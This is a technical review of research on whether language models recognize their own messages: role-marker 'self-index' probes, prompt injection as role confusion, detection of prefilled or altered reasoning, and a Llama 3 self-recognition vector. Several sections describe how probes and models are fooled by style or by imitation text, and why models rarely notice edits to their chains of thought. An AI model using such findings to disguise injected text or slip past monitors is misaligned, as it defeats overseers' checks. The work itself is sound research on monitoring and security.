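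A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the smallest ratio in at least 80 percent of the 75 test texts. The researchers checked this on the message and at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth meets this criterion at either place.

Of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, 13 had a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, the version attributed to the assistant was distinct from the others at all 64 layers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it was distinct at all 80 layers at the last token of the prompt but at none on the message itself, so a probe that used only the message would not have detected this difference.

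If no role were special, the assistant would still be the odd one out of the three roles in roughly a third of models, or about eight of the 25, so the count of 13 is less striking than it looks. The models' next-token predictions are better evidence because they show how large the effect is. Li and colleagues divided the difference in predictions between the assistant version and the other two by the difference between the user and system versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models with no self-index, 1.3 in models with only a self-index, and 5.1 in models that also recognized their own messages.

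They also checked whether any small change of context would have the same effect. They kept the text in a user message and changed one word in a sentence before it, for example from "hospital's" to "school's". In the models that recognized their own messages, this changed the predictions by a median of 8 percent as much as moving the text from an assistant message to a user message did. In the models with no self-index, the median was 81 percent.

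### Recognizing the stated source

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. The researchers counted a model as recognizing its own messages if its rate of answering "you" was at least 0.10 higher for assistant messages than for either other kind.

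| | Recognizes its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 | 6 |
| Has no self-index | 0 | 12 |

If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven models would be among the 13 with a self-index would be 1,716/480,700, or about 0.004. The calculation is for independent models, but the seven include two gpt-oss models and two versions of Qwen3.8, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The pattern also held in the second arrangement, where five of 17 models recognized their own messages and all five had a self-index.

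Performance described here as "recognizing" varies widely. After written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 percent of assistant messages, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17 percent of assistant messages and 5 percent of system messages. None of the models had written the texts, so the correct answer was always the source indicated by the role marker.

The six models with only a self-index are a reason to interpret probes cautiously. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the index at all 40 layers, but without reasoning it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for assistant messages and 0.54 for others. A probe could presumably read the stated source from the model's activations, even though the model's answers hardly depended on that source.

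### Replacing a few coordinates

To test whether the models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of the fitting texts differed most. Let B be the matrix of these directions, x an activation, and y the activation at the same place when the same text has the other role. The edit is

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

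This replaces x's coordinates along the eight directions with y's and leaves the rest of x unchanged. For example, if x is (3, 1, 2), y is (1, 4, 5) and the only direction is the first axis, the result is (1, 1, 2).

"Removal" gives an assistant message the coordinates of the user version, and "installation" does the reverse. The researchers applied the edits at every layer, to the message and the text that followed it, but not to the role marker. The table shows what share of the gap between the two original rates of "you" each edit closed.

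| Model | Rate of "you", assistant / user message | Removal | Installation | Removal, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
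| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal worked in every case, leaving a rate of at most 0.07. Installation worked less consistently and had very little effect on GLM-5.3-Flash. Replacing only eight directions per layer was often enough to produce the other role's answer, which is informative because replacing every coordinate would do so almost automatically.

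Random directions had little effect in the Qwen, gpt-oss and GLM models, but a noticeable one in the two models with the smallest gaps. They are also a lenient control, as in tests of projection. Swapping the coordinates of user and system messages is a stricter control because those messages differ in role. In the Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss tests, this swap raised the rate of "you" by at most 0.10.

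The edits did no obvious general damage. Under both edits, every model still correctly gave the last number in the message, or the product of two unrelated numbers, at least 93 percent of the time. In the Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss models, most of the effect came from the template's end-of-message tokens and the first two thirds of the network, although the index was still readable in the later layers.

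### A game that never asks who wrote the message

A direction that changes the model's answer "you" when it is asked who wrote a message might affect only that answer. Li and colleagues therefore had the models play a number-guessing game in which one player, the setter, chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter. If it is an assistant message, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it is a user message, the model should guess. The model needs the stated source to play correctly, even though nobody asks it who wrote the message.

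The researchers used two versions of the rules and applied the edits only where a model first passed a check on unedited text. MiMo and EXAONE failed this check because they mostly acted as the setter regardless of who had made the announcement. Nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and rules remained, each with two edits.

In gpt-oss-120b, removal reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the setter from 100 percent to zero. In gpt-oss-20b, installation raised that share by 56 or 72 percentage points, depending on the rules. But removal had no effect in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, and installation had no effect in the same model with reasoning. Of the 18 effects, five were zero and none was in the wrong direction. Random directions changed the share by at most 2 points. The self-index evidently affects more than one kind of behavior, though some models must also have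 other ways of tracking their role in the game.

### Differences between templates

Even when the text is identical in every role, its surroundings often differ by more than the role's name. Many chat templates, the programs that add role markers to a conversation, give assistant messages extra formatting. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant message.

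Li and colleagues tested the same model without this block. With reasoning turned off, the message stood apart at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, so the model would no longer count as having a self-index. Its probability of answering "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning turned on, the index remained at 51 layers, and the model still attributed 63 percent of assistant messages to itself. Hiding the two extra tokens in the gpt-oss models lowered the rate of "you" less, from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger one.

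All seven models that recognized their own messages in the main test have templates with extra formatting. The formatting isn't essential in every model, because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had a self-index without it. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds none, recognized its own messages when they followed a user's request. Li and colleagues also point out that installation works in user messages, which lack this formatting, so the internal coordinates are enough to produce the claim. The formatting could still be what normally sets those coordinates.

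They suspect that training models to act as agents explains why Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index and Qwen3.6-27B, with the same architecture, does not. But formatting could also explain the difference, because the older model's template doesn't add the empty block, and the newer model fails the criterion without the block when reasoning is off. Testing both models with the same formatting would be a fairer comparison.

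These experiments also need to control for position, because role markers of different lengths shift the text that follows. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes models that seemed to have learned to separate system from user text, but were giving special treatment to whatever was closest to the start of the input. When Li and colleagues matched the positions in Qwen3.8-27B, its answers barely changed, and the probability of "you" was 0.791 instead of 0.795.

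### The same claim in different roles

The design also works when researchers can see only a model's answers. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put an incorrect claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the claim.

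In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside role significantly increased corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, but many of the effects were too large to be chance. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the low rate of correction in their own reasoning was partly a failure to report the error.

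The comparison with the model's own reasoning changes more than the role, because the claim appears once in that condition and twice in the others. A claim repeated in a separate message is easier to notice, whatever its label. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by adding plain brackets and unlabeled wrappers in one setting, and concluded that the separation and the role each contributed. Comparing the outside roles with each other isolates the role better, since they all repeat the claim. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected 60 percent of the arithmetic errors in user messages and 87 percent in stored memory, but only 3 percent in tool output.

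### A probe trained on roles can still respond to style

Same-text data is also useful for training probes. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each in five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's private reasoning. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the role from the activation at each token, excluding the role tags. They are interested in security, because a model that mistakes the source of a text may give it the wrong authority.

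The content was the same in every role, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. One reader who commented on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, a forum version of the work, at first missed this and objected that the probes had probably learned what assistant text or reasoning looks like. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing how the training data worked. Ye and colleagues also added filler text to equalize positions, and they accepted a probe only if it worked on web text and real conversations that it had not seen in training.

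The next test applied the probes to text whose style and tag did not match. In a conversation about gardening, the probes assigned gpt-oss-20b's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 percent with correct tags, 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation marked as user text.

A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each text's original role, first with the correct tags and then with all the text tagged as tool output.

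| Model | User text, correct tags | User text, tool tags | Assistant text, correct tags | Assistant text, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

A probe trained only on tags can still respond to style. Suppose an assistant tag adds 1 to the probe's "assistant" score, a tool tag subtracts 1, and an assistant-like style adds 4. In the training data, every copy of a passage has the same style, so only the tag can separate the copies. But real assistant text with a tool tag scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe still labels it as assistant text. Holding style constant in training keeps the probe from learning style as a shortcut, but it doesn't make the probe's direction perpendicular to style.

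The overlap probably arises because the models themselves infer a text's role partly from its style. It could also be an accident, since ordinary web text contains little assistant-style prose or model reasoning, and training gave the probe no reason to ignore those styles. But an accidental overlap would often point to the wrong role, and in all four models user text looked like user text to the probe and assistant text like assistant text. According to Ye and colleagues, style and tags shift the activations along the same direction, but style does so more strongly.

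The cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. The token without the space strongly raised the probe's reasoning score, while the other did not.

The tags still had some effect. If every token had the average score, the drop from 99.7 to 87.6 percent for gpt-oss-20b would mean that the log-odds fell from 5.8 to 2.0. Such changes look small when probabilities are near 100 percent, so a study of this kind should also report log-odds. The probe must also divide 100 percent among the roles it was trained on, even for text without tags.

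This helps reconcile the results with those of Li and colleagues, who found strong effects of role markers in the same two gpt-oss models. Their texts were neutral, so the marker was the only clue to the source. A marker can have a clear effect on neutral text and still have less effect than a strong style when the two conflict. Repeating their test with text that sounds like a user or an assistant would show how much of the self-index remains.

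Ye and colleagues had each model write the assistant responses that it later read, so a high assistant score on these responses could reflect the general assistant style, the model's own habits, or both. Adding responses by another assistant would separate these explanations and make the role probe a useful check on authorship.

### A replication and a reply

Ye and colleagues also reported that the probe's score for a passage predicts how the model responds to it. In August 2026, Owain Mogford repeated parts of the work with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The main effects were in the same direction as in the original work. Mogford then asked whether the model uses what the probe measures or whether the score only changes along with style.

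Mogford compared passages in the style of the model's reasoning with plain rewrites of the same passages. About 95 percent of the difference between their activations lay outside the probe's role directions. This does not necessarily count against the probe, because a rewrite changes many things besides the apparent role. If the figure refers to squared length, the remaining 5 percent is also far more than the roughly 0.1 percent that four random directions would cover in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

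The other, more serious result is that the probe's score no longer predicted the model's response among passages of the same style. The response occurred for 12 of 16 styled passages and 4 of 16 plain ones, so any score that is higher for the styled group will predict it overall. Sentence length might predict it just as well. An authorship probe can appear to predict a model's claims in the same way, so it is worth testing the prediction within each style.

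Mogford also changed the activations directly. Pushing them along the probe's direction barely affected the responses, but so did pushing them along a direction chosen specifically to change the responses. Replacing the whole representation of a passage did have an effect, but so did a random change of the same size. These results, from one model and 16 prompts, are inconclusive.

Charles Ye (charlescye) largely agreed. Ye described the probe's directions as "downstream measurements" of the model's internal sense of role, not the cause of its behavior. Early attempts to steer the model with them had looked promising but were not robust. Ye thought that prediction failed within a style because the scores there vary too little. This range restriction is hard to rule out with so few passages. Ye also conceded that rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

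Ye considers a different experiment better evidence. It kept the wording of a passage fixed and changed only what the surrounding text stated about its source, and the probe's score for the passage still predicted the response. Ye argues that whatever produces this pattern must be the perceived role or part of it. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that perceived source affects behavior, but it defines "role" broadly enough to include almost anything that changes with the tags. The probe still isn't a pure measure of the stated source, because its score also rises when the text merely sounds like the role.

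## Testing whether a model can tell its own turn from inserted text

When a model answers a question, its activations may contain information about authorship that the text lacks. Its activations over the question can already reflect what it is about to say, and words that a researcher inserts may conflict with this plan, even if the same model wrote them another time in its usual style.

Text is on-policy if the model sampled it in the same context in which it is now reading it. A prefill is text in the model's own turn that the model did not generate there. For example, if the model answers "Describe haggis" with a sentence that opens "Haggis is", that opening is on-policy, but it becomes a prefill when copied into the model's turn after "Think of a food". The words and the generator are the same in both cases, so style alone can't explain a difference in how the model processes them. Both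 copies have to be in the model's own turn, because Li and colleagues found that a role marker can change the activations for identical text.

Since identical tokens give identical activations, the model can only judge how likely it was to write them. Suppose it picks haggis in 2 of 100 free answers, and a researcher adds 100 answers with an inserted opening about haggis. An answer about haggis then has a 100/102, or 98 percent, chance of being an insertion. If the openings have the same wording, calling them all insertions is a good guess, but it is wrong about the two answers the model wrote.

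There is fair evidence that activations over a prompt contain information about the reply. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes on these activations to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length and the choice of character in a story. But a probe can find a plan that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters had information at a line break that could have served as a plan, but their output depended on the last word token instead.

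*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires a plan to cause a later word and shape the words leading up to it. In the Qwen3 models that met this definition, features for a planned word such as "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, seldom planned far ahead. A stored intention therefore probably covers a topic or the next few words, not a whole answer.

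### Entropy on own and other text

G. and Lindsey first looked for signs that a model reacts to its own text even when it isn't asked about authorship, by measuring the entropy of its next-token predictions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. The two kinds of text also differ in format and subject, so this gap is weak evidence that the model is reacting to authorship.

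The earlier comparison, in which five models read their own and one another's answers, is much fairer. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those. In models of around 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 lower on a model's own answers, a far smaller gap than the one between chat replies and web text. Style could still explain the lower entropy, because a model can presumably predict its own habits of phrasing easily.

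To find out when the effect appears, G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3 32B at four stages of training:

| Stage | Entropy on own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| After training on example answers | Lower in assistant turns, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | Lower in assistant turns, in user turns and without role markers |
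| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Slightly lower still in all three formats |

The middle two stages train a model on a fixed set of answers rather than on answers it samples as it learns, so the effect evidently doesn't require training on the model's own samples. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on assistant turns makes the model more confident on those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

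These comparisons are weaker than the five-by-five one because each version of OLMo read its own new answers, while the other models' answers stayed the same. Later versions may just write text that is more predictable to any model. Having every version read every other version's answers would show whether they do.

### Input surprise

Surprise describes how unlikely a token turned out to be:

S = −log p(token)

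A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy of those predictions. Text from elsewhere usually has a higher average surprise.

G. and Lindsey tested whether surprising input makes the model less certain about what follows. They kept a context fixed, added one token, and compared the entropy before it (H) with the entropy after it (H′). They repeated this with tokens ranging from very likely to unlikely. The results roughly followed a straight line:

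(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

With the invented values a = 0.2, β = −0.3 and H = 1, a token with the expected surprise of 1 lowers the entropy to 0.7, while a token with a surprise of 3 raises it to 1.1. A run of tokens with the expected surprise therefore makes the model more and more certain, but text from another source keeps interrupting this process.

The slope a was similar for the chat model on chat prompts, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The intercept β was strongly negative only on chat prompts. However, all the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, where entropy may fall for reasons other than the chat format.

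An intervention supports the mechanism. G. and Lindsey averaged Llama's activations for different levels of surprise and pushed new activations towards these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The model also had a readable representation of entropy itself, but pushing activations along that representation across a range of 0.93 changed the actual entropy in chats by only 0.04.

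The directions for these quantities also depended on whose text the model was reading. G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced the model's turns with turns written by Qwen-2.5-3B. The directions for the model's own turns were nearly perpendicular to those for the replacements. A probe could probably use such a large difference, but the difference could have come from style, since the much smaller Qwen model writes differently.

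Surprise can't separate style from intention either. An unfamiliar phrase is surprising, and so is a familiar phrase on an unexpected topic.

### Openings written for another question

G. and Lindsey therefore used openings the model had written itself. They made eight pairs of prompts, each with one open-ended request and one specific request of the same length in tokens. For example, "Think of a historical figure" went with "Describe Genghis Khan". The model answered the specific request, and the researchers kept the first few tokens.

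In 50 answers to each open-ended request, the chat model's choice of topic was much more concentrated than the base model's. An opening on another topic was therefore likely to conflict with what the chat model had been about to write. The researchers placed each opening after each of the two requests and measured entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens. The chat model's entropy was higher after the open-ended request in all eight domains. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice the model had not yet made.

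The opening's style was the same after both requests, but the requests themselves could affect entropy. To remove this effect as well, a researcher can sample text X after prompt A and text Y after prompt B, then have the model read each text after each prompt. With m for the entropy or a probe's score, the effect of reading a text after its own prompt is

½ · [m(A, X) + m(B, Y) − m(A, Y) − m(B, X)]

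If X contains an unusual phrase that adds 2 to the score after either prompt, the 2 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Anything specific to one prompt cancels in the same way. The remaining effect comes from the match between prompt and text, which includes a match in topic.

### Replacing the stored states

The next experiment asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for an explicit verdict. It relies on the way a transformer retrieves earlier information. For each token, every attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use to look up information about that token. The experiment went as follows:

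1. The instructions told the model that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They asked it to answer the question, analyze the answer and then give a verdict.
2. The model answered an open-ended request, either freely or after an opening that it had written for the specific request.
3. The researchers replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the paired specific request. They left the words of the conversation unchanged.
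4. They checked whether the verdict changed.

After a free answer, the model normally reported, correctly, that nothing had been inserted. With the states replaced, it reported an insertion in all eight domains, for at least one choice of when to replace them. Replacing them from the first generated token led to this report in five of the eight.

The opposite test used the five domains in which the model reliably detected short inserted openings, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing stored states so that they matched the opening lowered this probability to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

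Even when the researchers made the replacement after the answer was complete, just as the model began its analysis, it could change the model's verdict from "prefilled" to "not prefilled" or the other way round. The activations on the answer were the same as before, so a probe on them would give the same score with or without the replacement.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a pure style account than any probe on finished text, because a model that judged the answer only by its style would reach the same verdict on the same answer whatever was in the states for the user's request. The instructions even told the model to look for abrupt changes of style and phrasing that didn't sound like its own. In one published example, the model cited a slightly poetic sentence as its reason for suspecting an insertion. Such explanations evidently don't reliably show what determines the verdict.

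G. and Lindsey also tested whether the replacement worked through the representations of entropy and surprise. At each layer, they calculated how it changed the output of attention and split the change into two parts:

change = part inside the entropy and surprise subspace + remainder

Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the full effect. The first result is more informative, because the remainder covers most of the activation space and its effect is unsurprising. This suggests that a model's explicit verdict and its lower entropy on its own text depend on different mechanisms, so a probe for one may not detect the other. The late replacement also supports this, because it changed the verdict while leaving any trace of surprise on the answer's tokens in place.

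The evidence comes from one model and eight pairs of simple prompts.

### Topic mismatch

The states at the user's tokens represent both the question and any plan for answering it. With the states for "Describe haggis" in place, a free answer about pizza no longer fits the question, so any reader might suspect an insertion, while an opening about haggis now fits. The model could therefore judge the pizza answer to be inserted and the haggis opening to be its own by comparing each with the question, without using a stored intention.

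The verdicts before the replacement are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" would be an odd way to begin that answer. When Llama wrote its own answer to a similar request about physics, it began "The concept I've chosen to explain is". It may have detected that the inserted opening sounded like a reply to a different question.

A better test would use two open-ended requests that allow the same answers but lead the model to different ones. Suppose "Think of a food" usually led to pizza and "Pick something to eat" usually led to sushi. Pizza would fit both requests. If swapping the requests' stored states still changed the verdict, a mismatch between question and answer would be a much less likely explanation.

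Models do much worse when inserted text fits the question. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open models could detect changes to the reasoning they write before answering. In one test, the researchers replaced all of a model's reasoning with another model's reasoning on the same problem. The models had been told that a change was possible, but their accuracy was only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant.

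The models were also no better at noticing changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had added an irrelevant step, they found it 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time on one set of questions. They found paraphrased or missing steps less than 10 percent of the time. The difference suggests they mostly noticed irrelevant content.

The result shows that explicit recognition of inserted text is far from general, but it doesn't directly contradict G. and Lindsey. An open-ended request lets a model commit to one topic out of many, while a science or mathematics problem largely determines what the reasoning will be about. Another model's solution to such a problem may therefore conflict with little that the first model had planned.

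### A word the model did not choose

Style can matter even less in a one-word reply. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence before the forced reply. The vector was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for other words. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

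Two controls make the result more convincing. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the activations. Adding the "bread" vector after the reply, while the model was being asked about it, didn't produce the effect either, so the model's judgment evidently depended on its internal state before the word appeared.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree.

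Topic mismatch is still a possible explanation here. A vector for bread may make the sentence seem partly about bread, which would make "bread" a natural response. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence with the vector in place, to check that the vector wasn't overwriting the text. But a model that can copy the sentence may still have treated the vector as part of the sentence's meaning rather than as an intention. Lindsey notes that the model might consult an earlier intention, work out again what it would have said, or do something in between.

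In a separate experiment, Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected concept. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such success may only show that models can detect something unusual. They tested four open models with an extra condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and the models often reported an injection there too.

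The criticism applies less directly to the forced-word experiments. A general sense that something is unusual can't easily explain why the matching vector made the model accept the word while another word's vector did not. But the models in both sets of experiments may well use simpler cues than the word "introspection" suggests.

### Style and formatting cues

Style can strongly influence a verdict even if stored states contribute to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured this influence with questions about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee. They compared inserted text written by the model under study with versions that another model had rephrased without changing the position or arguments. They also varied whether the text agreed with the model's usual preference.

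The table shows how each change affected the odds that the model identified the text as inserted. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If a model detects 20 percent of insertions, a change with an odds ratio of 4.73 raises that to 54 percent.

| Model | Rephrased by another model | Contradicts the model's usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 |
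| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 (not significant) | 3.72 |

For the Claude models, another model's phrasing was a much stronger cue than an unexpected opinion. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

The Claude models detected insertions far less often when the inserted text imitated their own responses. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent in three settings to 6, 0 and 0 percent. The imitations still argued for the option that the model normally rejected, so a conflict with its preference rarely led it to report an insertion. This is a serious problem for the idea that models generally recognize their own turns by comparing them with a stored intention. However, the Claude models had to answer immediately, while Llama could analyze its answer first. Claude Opus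 4.5 did better on ordinary insertions when Wang and colleagues let it reason, so reasoning might also have helped it notice more of the imitations.

Cues can also come from the software that prepares the conversation. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, an evaluation program added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. The tags didn't appear in the program's transcript viewer, but the model received them as part of the text. On chat transcripts, they changed Claude Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points, and its explanations sometimes mentioned them. Researchers should therefore compare the exact input the model receives in each condition, including metadata and formatting, before treating a correct verdict as self-recognition.

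## Judging a published result: the self-recognition vector in Llama 3

Much of the later work on self-recognition builds on a vector that Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model. They released the study in 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025. Adding the vector to the model's activations made the model claim to have written almost any text, and removing it made such claims much rarer. These results leave open whether the vector represents the model's own writing, the usual style of AI assistants, or the decision to answer "me".

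### How well Llama 3 recognized its own text

Ackerman and Panickssery took human texts from four datasets and had Llama do the same tasks. CNN and XSUM contain summaries of news articles, Dolly contains summaries and other information drawn from Wikipedia articles, and SAD contains continuations of Reddit posts, legal text and other documents. They showed the model one text at a time, normally with the source article and the instructions given to the writer, and asked whether it had written the text. They then compared its answers for the two versions and counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, so a general tendency to answer "no" could not lower the score.

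| Dataset | Chat model | Chat model, text alone | Base model | Picking the more predictable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 40.6% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% | 64% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 65.6% | 48.5% | 99% |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which the chat model's text had a lower perplexity than the human text. With the usual context, the chat model recognized its own writing slightly better than chance on every dataset except Dolly. Any explanation of the vector therefore has to be consistent with this weak self-recognition.

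### How they made the vector

The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose 734 pairs of model and human texts on which Llama had been both confident and right.
2. Ask about each text again, this time with two options such as "Someone else" and "Me", varying the wording and balancing which option came first. Llama was right about 68 percent of the time. Keep the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.
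3. Subtract the average activation for the human texts from the average for Llama's own texts, and scale the difference to length one.
4. Build a "nuisance" vector from simple prompts that make the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and pronouns such as "I" or "He". Project it out of the vector from step 3.

They did this at every layer and looked most closely at the last token before the answer. The most effective vector came from layer 16 of 32.

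The nuisance projection removes directions for particular answer words but not for writing style, because none of the prompts used to construct it contrasted one style with another.

In the earlier notation, Llama's texts differ from human ones by r + s, where r is the assistant register and s is the model's own habits. The selection adds something else. In all 290 pairs, Llama answered "me" for its own text and "someone else" for the human text. If d is the shift that comes with deciding to answer "me", the contrast at the last token is

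r + s + d

So author and answer are perfectly correlated in the data behind the vector, because it includes no human texts that the model labeled as its own and no model texts that it labeled as not its own. Selecting only texts that the model judged confidently and correctly probably also exaggerates r, since those texts are likely to be the most stereotyped.

The discarded pairs could have separated these parts. If Llama got exactly one text in a pair right, it gave both texts the same answer, so the difference between their activations would contain r + s but little of d. Assuming the 68 percent refers to single judgments, about 420 of the 444 discarded pairs were of this kind.

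The projection did not completely remove even the answer wording. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B, the model normally chose B. Pushing its activations along the vector made it choose A, and they concluded that the vector still contained some bias toward A. A strong push in the opposite direction made the model abbreviate Maine as "Mn" instead of "Me". Each result comes from a single prompt, but a probe for the answer letter would have been a quick way to check the projection.

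The vector also varied between datasets. Vectors from the three summary datasets had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.49 to 0.51 with the vector from SAD's continuations. If two vectors of length one have a shared part and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine equals the squared length of the shared part. The shared part would then make up about half of each vector's squared length. It could represent the decision to say "me", while the rest represents the style of each kind of text, although sampling noise and differences between the prompts would also lower the cosine.

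### Evidence that style matters

In a test with pairs of texts, Llama at first distinguished its own writing from other AI models' writing on three of the four datasets. Trimming all texts to the same length mostly removed this ability, but Llama could still tell its own texts from human ones. Before trimming, its CNN and XSUM summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. On Dolly, the human texts were longer, which misled Llama, so trimming improved its accuracy at telling its own texts from human ones.

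We would expect this if the remaining signal were mostly r, although Ackerman and Panickssery also see it as compatible with true self-recognition.

The highest-scoring texts along the vector also suggest an assistant style. One reassures the reader that it's okay to take things one step at a time, and another praises people who donate socks. The lowest-scoring texts include an angry Reddit comment telling someone to stop replying and an academic passage about computing infrastructure. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the top texts as "cheery and conversational" and the bottom ones as unpleasant or technically complex. They note that post-training would have taught Llama to produce the first kind and avoid the second.

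Five examples from each end of a scale are weak evidence about the texts in between, but they suggest an easy experiment, scoring angry or technical texts by Llama and cheerful texts by humans. If the vector tracks authorship, Llama's texts should still score higher.

The third sign of style is how early the response appears. The activations of the text itself matched the vector most closely at layers 4 to 6, without any question about authorship. The base model showed a similar pattern, and its average score along the layer-16 vector was also higher for the self-written texts, so post-training can't have created this part of the response. The base model evidently represents some difference between the two kinds of text but can't use it to answer the authorship question.

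### Evidence for something more

The base model's failure is the main evidence that post-training contributes to self-recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that a model has to see its own outputs in training before it can recognize them. They also considered whether the base model failed because its writing was too close to human writing, but it could barely tell the chat model's texts from human ones either.

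However, base models often answer direct questions badly even when they have the relevant information. Laubrock found that the base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89 percent of the German chat messages when the two options were in one order and for 0 percent when the order was reversed, although a probe could separate the texts. A base model that fails to answer correctly may therefore have the information but lack a way of connecting it to the question.

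Both the Llama base model and the chat model wrote longer summaries than the humans, but the chat model treated length as a sign of its own work, while the base model treated it as a sign that someone else was the author. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned a true fact about its own habits. It may equally have learned that assistants write at greater length than journalists, which would be enough to get the right answer here.

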